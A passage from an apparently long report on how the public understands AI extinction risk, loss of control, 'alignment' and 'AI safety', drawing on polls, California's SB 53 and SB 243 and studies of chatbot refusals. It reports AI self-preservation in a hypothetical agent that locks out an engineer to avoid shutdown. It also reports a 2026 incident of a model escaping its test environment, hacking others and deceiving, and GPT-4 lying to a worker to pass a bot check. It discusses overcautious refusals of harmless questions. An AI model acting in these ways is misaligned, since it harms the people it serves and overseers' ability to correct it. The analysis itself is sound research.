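| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose AI |
| Jain, June 2026 | Two most important political issues | 6% chose AI |

"Concerned" mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be. A father who is asked how concerned he is that a car will hit his daughter on her way to school may say "very" because he is thinking about how terrible it would be, although he knows it almost certainly won't happen and lets her walk every day. Another father who agrees with him completely about the danger may say "not very" because he is thinking about the odds.

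The wording of the rest of the question also matters. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's statement that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, partly because a threat to survival may not end in extinction.

The polls also differed in how many people gave an opinion. In YouGov's survey, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, its figure would have been about 54%, which would account for roughly a third of the 28-point gap between the polls. The wording, the September events and the different ways of recruiting people must account for the rest.

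Combining "very" and "somewhat" concerned also hides how strongly people feel. In the April 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs.

People use "likely" for very different probabilities. One respondent may call a 20% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" because it is far higher than it should be, while another reserves the phrase for anything above even odds. The questions from Yahoo and The Argument, as reported, also set no time limit, which can make a large difference to the answers. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which asked about human extinction from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51% within a thousand years. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in the year 2900 can truthfully call it likely and see no reason to worry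 about it now.

Politico's poll used a different scale, on which people rated how large the risk was. People can rate a risk as moderate without expecting the outcome, as a surgeon does when warning of complications. Headlines tend to report all of these answers as fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's article, whose title describes most Americans as "terrified", are both about the Politico poll. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) similarly changes Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear". When YouGov let people choose words for their feelings about advances in AI in April 2026, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". More people may have been scared by September, but neither the Politico nor the Quinnipiac poll measured this.

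A survey can measure people's priorities only by making them choose between issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction was likely, only about 2% of voters both held that view and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction was likely listed AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

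Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent has a good reason to name something other than extinction. People may also think extinction is far off, or that no politician could prevent it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives.

Extinction seems to have low salience in Britain too. In the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, when the news was full of warnings about humanity's future, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society.

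Voters can quickly come to care about an issue they had given low priority. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans, which became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. The comparison fits mass unemployment or a serious cyberattack better than extinction, which no voters would survive. A smaller disaster or a convincing warning would have to change their minds about extinction beforehand. Jain's survey took place three months before the September warnings, and the share of voters who give AI priority may have grown since.

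### Why people disagreed with the Statement on AI Risk

People can think something is possible without making it a priority, which also affects how to read support for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In a poll of Americans that year by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said it was because other priorities mattered more.

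The statement combines two claims, that AI poses some risk of extinction and that the world should treat reducing that risk as a priority. People can accept the first and reject the second. Someone who thinks AI might well end humanity one day, but that climate change should come first because it is already killing people, would disagree with the statement. The 26% who disagreed may therefore include people who think AI could cause extinction.

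Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand may agree with the statement because even a risk that small seems worth preventing. Agreeing does not require giving up money or attention for any other cause, so the same person might well leave AI out if asked to choose two political issues. The 59% in Rethink Priorities' study and the 6% in Jain's survey can therefore both be accurate.

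This kind of disagreement is also easier for the AI safety community to address than disbelief. Evidence that AI is dangerous would do little to persuade someone who already thinks so but cares more about something else. An argument about how much the two causes really compete would work better.

### Are the answers made up on the spot?

People often answer survey questions about subjects they have never considered. They form an opinion from the wording of the question, the questions before it and whatever comes to mind, and might give a different answer a week later. Survey researchers sometimes call such answers "non-attitudes". If most answers about extinction were non-attitudes, the polls would measure people's reactions to a frightening sentence much more than their beliefs.

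Some people evidently express concern about almost any catastrophe that a pollster describes. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. When people had to choose the most likely causes in August 2025, only 2% chose an alien invasion. The percentages for AI were much higher on both questions, but AI's also dropped sharply when people had to choose, from 46% to 16%.

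Naming a cause seems to create some of the concern. In the 2023 poll, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending before any causes were mentioned, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The poll measured concern rather than probability, so the term doesn't strictly apply. Still, people with a settled view of extinction would probably not have become so much more worried when nuclear weapons were mentioned. For AI the increase was only three points, which could be chance.

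YouGov also asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so anyone who worries about them ending humanity should also be concerned about "a technology" doing so. The lower figure suggests that people reacted to the phrase rather than thinking of specific technologies that could kill everyone.

In the Yahoo survey, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, yet 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have called both likely. "Somewhat likely" is vague enough to apply to two outcomes that exclude each other, but many respondents probably judged each statement by itself.

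Seventeen percent of respondents told Politico that it was "almost certain" AI could destroy humanity. Some may have meant that it is almost certainly possible, which is a modest claim. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the companies that make it. Few voters had ranked AI as a top issue three months earlier, which would be hard to explain if one in six adults expected AI to kill them and their children.

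Two YouGov polls from April 2023 offer some evidence that people weren't making up their answers. Made-up answers should change with the surrounding questions, but the second poll changed those questions and still found 46% concerned. It also tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned only technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it added their critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, the poll could not have detected a difference of a few points, but if people had no views of their own, the one-sided version should have raised support more.

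Between 36% and 46% of Americans were concerned in every YouGov survey from April 2023 to April 2026. These figures are weaker evidence that individuals hold steady views than they may seem, because the totals could stay similar even if people answered almost at random, just as a thousand coin tosses give about 500 heads every time. To find out whether individuals' views are steady, pollsters would have to ask the same people twice and count how many changed their answer.

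Differences between groups are more informative, because random answers would not produce them. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. This suggests that opinions about extinction are not mostly improvised, since improvised opinions would probably be most common among the people who know least.

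Age may explain part of this, since younger people use AI more and worry more about several other causes of extinction. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and such polls can be badly wrong about young adults. But Quinnipiac, which recruits respondents at random, found even more concern, so careless answers from an online panel can't be the whole explanation.

The recent rise is also hard to explain by people making up answers on the spot. The share of concerned Americans went from 36% to 45% while YouGov's question stayed the same, and the change since 2023 was concentrated among liberals. Something outside the survey must have changed their answers, whether news about AI, their own use of it or what politicians they trust were saying. An opinion borrowed from a politician may be shallow, but the respondent already held it before the survey.

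Most of these answers probably express a real but loosely held unease about where AI is going, which people report as "concerned", "likely" or "moderate risk" depending on the options they are given. Changes over time in the answers to a single, identically worded question are therefore better evidence of public opinion than the result of any one poll. Campaigners who cite the 73% as a mandate to prevent extinction and sceptics who cite the 6% as proof that nobody believes in the danger are both reading too much into the figures.

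## Losing control of AI: what people picture and what researchers mean

People who fear losing control of AI can mean at least four different things. The table shows who has lost control in each case and whether anyone could still switch the AI off.

| What has happened | Who lacks control | Can anyone still switch the AI off? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers have fallen behind | Parliaments and regulators | Yes, the company that runs it |
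| Companies answer to nobody | The public | Yes, but only if the company wants to |
| A person depends on the tool | That person | Yes, at a cost to the person |
| People cannot correct or stop the system | Everyone, including its makers | No |

Alignment researchers usually mean the case in the last row, but surveys often put several of these worries in one category. For instance, the man Kennedy and colleagues quote as an example of Pew's "control" category was worried about slow regulation. He thought it would be very hard to put "risk management strategies, plans, policies and legislation" in place. A good law would ease his worry, but it would do little for someone who fears a machine no one can control, unless it took effect before the machine was built.

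Research on chatbot users has a similar problem. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) sorts users' online posts into themes, and the theme "Autonomy and Sense of Control" covers both lost personal agency and human extinction. One user felt "genuinely terrified" after reading what experts think of AI risk. Another worried that a chatbot inclined to "catalog my weaknesses" would use people instead of helping them if it had more power.

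### How the four worries are related

These worries all predate ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain, and 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed governments "too weak to reel in the maniacs" who create AI. Others blamed business, and one wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". A respondent who described AI as worrying wrote that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", which could mean dependence on AI, rebellious machines or both.

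Pew found that 56% of AI experts and 58% of the US public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, according to *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM.

Slow laws and unaccountable companies could also contribute to a system that nobody can stop. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that if preventing loss of control takes a lot of work, intense competition makes companies less likely to do it. The man Pew quoted and an alignment researcher might therefore support the same law.

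Dependence can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI system has run a country's power grid for ten years and the engineers who used to run it have retired. The minister in charge can still order a shutdown, but the country would lose power, so she never does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that economies, cultures and states could each gradually drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of their work, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

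Chin and colleagues complain that even researchers who write at length about losing control rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they add that control always depends on who has it and at what level. A company may have full control of a chatbot while its users have none. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if a faulty system disrupts the food supply.

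By this definition, all four worries can be about real losses of control. But it is so broad that a farmer who loses a crop to hail has also lost some control. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed and don't require superintelligence. Their definition makes sense of what the public says, but a researcher who wants to single out an AI that nobody can stop still needs a narrower term.

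### The film image and the researchers' account

In the familiar film plot, a machine becomes conscious, turns against people and attacks them. The researchers' argument requires only a capable system that has a goal nobody intended and resists correction because correction would interfere with that goal. The system need not hate anyone or feel anything. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online whatever happens. When an engineer tries to shut the agent down for repairs, it locks her out of her account because the website would go offline without it.

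The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that makes paperclips and uses up everything people need to live. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes this as devastation "without malice, merely by efficient optimization". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the problem to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too.

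Fiction usually explains the danger differently. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear.

- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity as they become more like machines.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
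- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that AI will turn against them.

Each hope for AI turns into its corresponding fear if people lose control of the machines. An army with intelligent weapons is powerful only as long as it controls them. In a lecture, Dihal argued that machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that these same qualities would let them choose not to. In the Midas story, by contrast, the harm comes from a wish granted exactly as stated. Alignment researchers worry about both possibilities, since a system may pursue a badly chosen goal exactly as given or learn a different goal from the one its makers chose.

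It is difficult to tell how many people have the film version in mind. In the British survey, 44% had heard of the story that the survey's researchers labelled "uprising", 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely. But the sentence respondents read was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It doesn't mention rebellion, hatred or consciousness, and an alignment researcher could agree with it.

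Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. Better-off respondents were more likely than poorer ones to have heard the uprising story (47% against 39%). This difference surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate AI news with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Films may still influence people who don't mention them. A University of Texas study described in Communications of the ACM found that people who think films and television portray AI realistically were more likely to imagine "apocalyptic robots" than AI that takes jobs or spies on people. The study found an association, so people who already expected such robots may have found the films more convincing.

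Part of the film image may come from a tendency to assume that a machine that acts independently must also have feelings, and that a machine with feelings must act independently. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with Corion, their fictional assistant. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who read that it was not. In a second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings rated it about 37 points more autonomous than people who read that it had none.

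In that second experiment, which had 256 participants, reading that Corion had feelings also made people see AI in general as more harmful. This effect did not appear in two larger experiments, which described feelings and autonomy separately. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a machine with feelings seems threatening when people assume it is also independent. This could explain why participants in the FrameWorks Institute's research seemed reassured by a definition of AI as unconscious. They may have concluded, wrongly, that an unconscious machine could not act by itself.

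Some well-informed people reject the danger for a related reason. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Twelve guests described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. Several optimists replied that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that animals evolved. In two of the arguments, guests blamed the fear on a century of stories about robot takeovers.

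The point about evolution is a good answer to the fear of a machine that wants to dominate, but a weaker answer to the website agent example, because that agent's task gives it a reason to resist shutdown. People still disagree about whether real systems will pursue goals that stubbornly. In Field's survey, 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

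Researchers also find it hard to offer a better story than the films do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to "Vingean uncertainty", the difficulty of predicting what a more capable system will do. A spectator who couldn't predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could still be confident that it would beat an amateur. Similarly, a researcher may expect a superintelligence to get its way but be unable to say how. Any detailed scenario is partly guesswork and tends to sound like science fiction.

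### What "alignment" means to outsiders

There seems to be no good study of what ordinary people understand by "alignment". Pollsters have started to use the word. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a report on American opinion, has a section called "AI Alignment". *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) studies how Germans and Americans want AI systems to behave, and treats this as public opinion on alignment. But people can have clear preferences about how a chatbot behaves without knowing that researchers call the subject alignment.

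Indirect evidence suggests that the word "alignment" conveys little. Even among Field's respondents, who had experience in machine learning, a third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The general public is unlikely to know more.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that, in everyday English, to be aligned with something is to agree with it or fit it. A voter who hears that a chatbot is "misaligned" may reasonably ask whom it disagrees with, and may suspect political bias. The word does not suggest a system that resists being switched off.

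Researchers don't agree on the meaning either. Jha and colleagues find three main uses in the technical literature.

- An aligned system reliably does the task that people give it.
- An aligned system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination or addiction.
- An aligned system does not pursue goals that could lead it to take over.

The phrase "AI alignment" began with the third use, around 2016, and spread to the others. Progress on alignment in one sense can be a setback in another. Teaching a chatbot to make fewer false statements improves its reliability, but someone who worries about AI takeover may object that it also makes a potentially dangerous system more competent. Jha and colleagues advise researchers to tell non-technical audiences that "alignment" has several meanings. The advice is sensible, though they did not test what such audiences understand.

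An AI can also be aligned without being controllable, which outsiders may not expect. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, ranks an AI that nobody can control but that improves human welfare above one that people can control but have failed to align. Someone who cares a great deal about self-government might well disagree, because people would be ruled by something they could not remove, even if it was benevolent.

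### Warnings from company heads and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the best evidence on whether the break-ins by AI models in 2026 made catastrophe seem more plausible. Engagious ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they react from moment to moment.

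The message began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moved on to emerging problems and then to future catastrophes, in which people use AI to do enormous harm or AI itself threatens humanity. It ended with proposals for regulation.

In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of a real incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

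The participants had not already heard of the incident, so news of it had not changed their minds by itself. They changed their minds when someone told them about it, using a script written to persuade.

The two rounds are also hard to compare. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had failed because users didn't think this was happening to them, and claimed instead that AI is dehumanising. No group in August heard the July version, so nobody can separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the other changes. The dials also record immediate reactions, which may not last until the next day.

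Engagious ran these groups to find a message that works. The firm specialises in testing and refining messages for businesses and advocates, according to its *Swing Voter Project*. It does not name a client for these groups, but it presents its main finding as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI's benefits and found it weak, so they evidently didn't accept everything they heard, although the firm may have put more effort into the script it was trying to improve.

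The incident reminded participants of films and television, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. The August script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which probably encouraged the comparisons. Some of these films are closer to the researchers' account than the usual image of a killer robot is. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because it considers the mission too important to put at risk. In *I, Robot*, a central computer seizes power to protect people from themselves. A researcher could use either film to explain how a machine might do terrible things in pursuit of a goal people gave it.

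A simple account of an incident can also mislead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) re-examines a popular story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The model pretended to be visually impaired to get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Researchers had told it to use the hiring site, given it an account and a false identity, and prompted it when it lost track. The model did make up the excuse, but the usual version also credits it with the plan, which makes the story sound much more sinister. The 2026 incidents involved far more independent action, but people can judge how much only if the account includes what the model was told to do and what access it was given.

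Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, which addresses the fear of an AI that nobody can stop. Others would have the government test AI systems and make companies report worrying incidents. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

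## What users mean by AI safety

People who ask whether a chatbot is safe are usually asking about it as a product. They want to know whether it could hurt them or their children, expose their private details or give them false answers. Some people also associate "AI safety" with rules on what a chatbot may say, which they may welcome or regard as censorship. None of these concerns involves a catastrophe, so a company could satisfy all of these users and still build a system that nobody can switch off.

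### A product that does not hurt its user

Child safety is the clearest case. Internet Matters, a British website for parents, publishes Peckham's *What is AI and is it safe?* alongside guides on scams, grooming, self-harm and screen time. On such a site, "safe" means that a child can use the product today without being harmed.

Much of the concern is about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. An analysis by a California Assembly committee mentions a Florida teenager who died by suicide after what looked like encouragement from a chatbot.

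Lawmakers have since tried to define what makes a chatbot harmless to children. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law restricting the chatbot features that companies can offer users under 18, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). For these users, a chatbot may not pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. A violation can cost the company up to $25,000.

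Researchers who accept the Safety conception would call this AI safety, but under the Catastrophic conception it is marginal. The technical problem may still interest an alignment researcher. A chatbot that encourages a boy to hurt himself is misaligned on a small scale, because its developers never wanted it to do that. But if the company earns more the longer people stay, a chatbot that keeps him talking until three in the morning may be aligned with the company's wishes and still be bad for him. New York's ban on building emotional dependency addresses this problem, which better alignment with the company's wishes would not solve.

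### California's two safety laws

In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws two weeks apart, and journalists and lawyers used the word "safety" for both. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* is about Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on catastrophic risk. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) and National Law Review's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025), which includes the phrase "Companion AI Safety", are about SB 243, on companion chatbots. The governor's office listed both bills together in a press release, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025).

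The table compares SB 53 and SB 243, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who offers companion chatbots to users in California |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a human |
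| Main duties | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Follow a published protocol on suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Suicide Prevention |

Under SB 53, the damage also counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight while carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. These scenarios are close to what the AI safety community worries about.

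Suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 separate suicides in a year. More than 50 people have died, but not in a single incident, so the deaths would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Legislators wrote SB 243 to address such deaths. Now suppose a model with no companion features helps someone make a virus. SB 53 covers that risk, but SB 243 does not. The same company can have duties under both laws, since SiliconANGLE names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the chatbot operators that SB 243 affects.

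Both laws are less strict than their descriptions may suggest. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and much narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version of SB 243 that an Assembly committee analysed would have required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, but the signed law does not. Some child protection groups and parts of the technology industry opposed SB 243.

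SB 243's protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. California closed much of this gap in September 2026 with another law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Xinhua reports that California also began to require independent audits and to make developers publish annual child safety risk assessments. The AI safety community asks for published risk assessments and outside checks too, to guard against catastrophe. Laws on child safety and laws on catastrophic risk increasingly use the same methods.

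### Personal data and fraud

The British public's concern about data use and cybercrime suggests that many users also expect a safe product to protect their personal information and not help criminals steal from them. Success would mean that their conversations stay private and that scams fail.

A researcher would probably classify most of this as security, privacy or misuse. The AI safety community's main concern is catastrophe. Fraud is far less severe, and how a company uses its own users' data is even further from that concern.

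"Security" can also refer to protecting different things. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, so that dangerous models aren't stolen. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds. Users want their messages protected, including from the company itself, which could secure its weights and still sell users' conversations to advertisers.

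### Answers people can trust

People choosing an AI service care at least as much about whether it is right as about whether it is harmless. In March 2024, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans, asking them to rate the importance of four criteria from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Criterion | United States | Germany |
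|---|---|---|
| Consistently accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans put accuracy first, while Germans put it slightly behind measures against harmful content. Accuracy and safety were separate criteria in the survey, so it doesn't show how many people regard accuracy as part of safety. The two are sometimes hard to separate. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone he can take two medicines together is an unsafe product in the ordinary sense of the word.

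Success here means that the chatbot answers correctly and admits when it doesn't have a good answer. Many researchers would accept this as safety, and so would the *International AI Safety Report*. Researchers who worry about loss of control pay more attention to deception, in which a system misleads people despite having the right information. The man with the medicines can't tell a mistake from a deception, and either could put him in hospital. The difference matters a great deal to researchers because a more capable system should make fewer mistakes but might deceive people more successfully.

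### Rules on what a chatbot may say

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests and usually call this a safety measure. The term covers both refusing to give dangerous instructions, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, and the very different case of refusing to produce an offensive joke or opinion.

Withholding dangerous instructions works if someone who wants to do harm gets no useful help. This standard is hard to meet because a refusal does little when the same information is in any library. For this reason, SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Researchers who fear engineered pandemics regard withholding such instructions as central to AI safety.

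There is no such agreed test for withholding opinions. When a chatbot declines to write a joke about a religion, one user thinks it is being polite and another thinks the company is deciding what people may laugh at. Few researchers who worry about extinction would call this refusal safety. But users may get the same sentence, "I can't help with that", in both cases, so they have no particular reason to think the two refusals serve different purposes.

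Most people also seem to want some limits on offensive content. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, commissioned surveys in 33 countries in October 2024 and found strong support for both government and company restrictions on generative AI. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group.

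People hold chatbots to a stricter standard than they hold one another. Latham reports that a majority of Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but a much smaller share would allow it with AI-generated content. In the survey of Americans and Germans, people who valued free speech more highly wanted more measures against harmful AI content, whereas earlier research on social media often found that such people resisted moderation. The researchers suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech in the same sense as a person's.

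Critics regard these attitudes as dangerous. The think tank's director, who wrote the article for FIRE, uses the term "Preemptive Safetyism" for blocking speech before anyone has created it. He is especially worried about governments, and cites Chinese chatbots that must avoid subjects such as Tiananmen. In 2024 his think tank gave six leading chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects, and they refused more than 40%. When it repeated the test a year later, they refused about 25%. He welcomes the fall, though a developer who trains chatbots not to cause offence might see it as a loss of safety.

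Many people fear both AI and censorship. FIRE (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in January 2026 and found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI. The same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human expression that uses AI, so at least 44% must have had both concerns. FIRE advocates for free speech, and "somewhat concerned" is easy to agree to, but the overlap suggests that people who want AI rules often fear them too.

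### How users experience refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 480 Americans reacted to different kinds of refusal. Participants asked chatbots ordinary questions while playing a role, such as how to make fire without matches, either as a camper or as a criminal who wanted to destroy evidence. They then got a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of safer information, or a vague answer that left out the useful details without saying so.

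Flat refusals were the least popular, lowering satisfaction by about 3.5 points on a seven-point scale compared with full answers. Offers of safer information and refusals with reasons each lowered it by about 2.7, and vague answers by only 1.4. Most ratings were almost the same whether participants were playing someone harmless or someone malicious.

Zheng and colleagues find it concerning that people preferred full answers even in the malicious roles, but the questions were all harmless in themselves, including how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. Most people would find it absurd for a chatbot to refuse these, whoever asked. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike overcautious refusals, but weak evidence about whether they want chatbots to withhold dangerous instructions.

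The popularity of vague answers is a problem if users should know when a chatbot is holding something back. Participants rated vague answers as at least as transparent as refusals that gave reasons, although the vague answers concealed that they were refusals. Participants saw each kind of answer only once. People who talk to a chatbot every day may learn to notice when it is refusing, as *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found among people who use chatbots for mental health support. One woman in that study said she had come to prefer flat refusals to gentle changes of subject because "they're easy to identify".

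Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Several users had felt rejected. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The developer intended this kind of reply as protection, but it made the product feel less safe to him. He no longer trusted it with his secrets, because "you're not sure what they're gonna use the information for".

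Another man was angry and sad when a chatbot stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but looking back, he thought it had done the right thing. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects of refusals higher (4.07) than the immediate effects (3.49), on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave slightly higher ratings than users (4.07 against 3.64), but with so few people the difference may be due to chance. The refusals they rated also came from news reports and online discussions, where bad experiences are overrepresented.

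SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and, from July 2027, to report how many referrals they made. The professionals interviewed generally supported referrals. But one user said that calling 988, the American crisis line, could bring the police to someone's door, and that she avoided it to protect her privacy. The number of referrals will show that companies are following the law, but not how many people called or whether the call helped them.

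No one in these studies was asked what "AI safety" means. But people who encounter it mainly through a chatbot that won't discuss a glass of wine may take a call for "more AI safety" as a call for more refusals.

### What polls about "safety" measure

Large majorities of Americans support "AI safety" when pollsters use the term. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favoured keeping the rules, and that 97% of respondents thought AI safety and security should be subject to some rules.

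Vigers and Lall acknowledge that respondents weren't asked which rules they had in mind. People with very different worries could have given the same answer, as with Quinnipiac's question about safety standards. The question also combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking only of hacked bank details.

The same problem affects the finding that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. One expert could spend a month checking how a system responds to a lonely thirteen-year-old, another could spend it checking whether the system tries to copy itself to another computer, and both could truthfully say they had tested the system's safety.

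In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the campaign group Demand Progress, 76% said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release, and 12% said they should not (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The question didn't specify any harm or standard of proof. A company might be able to show that its chatbot rarely gives children sexual content, but showing that a very capable future system will never resist its developers is a much harder, unsolved problem. People who answered yes may have wanted either kind of proof, or both.

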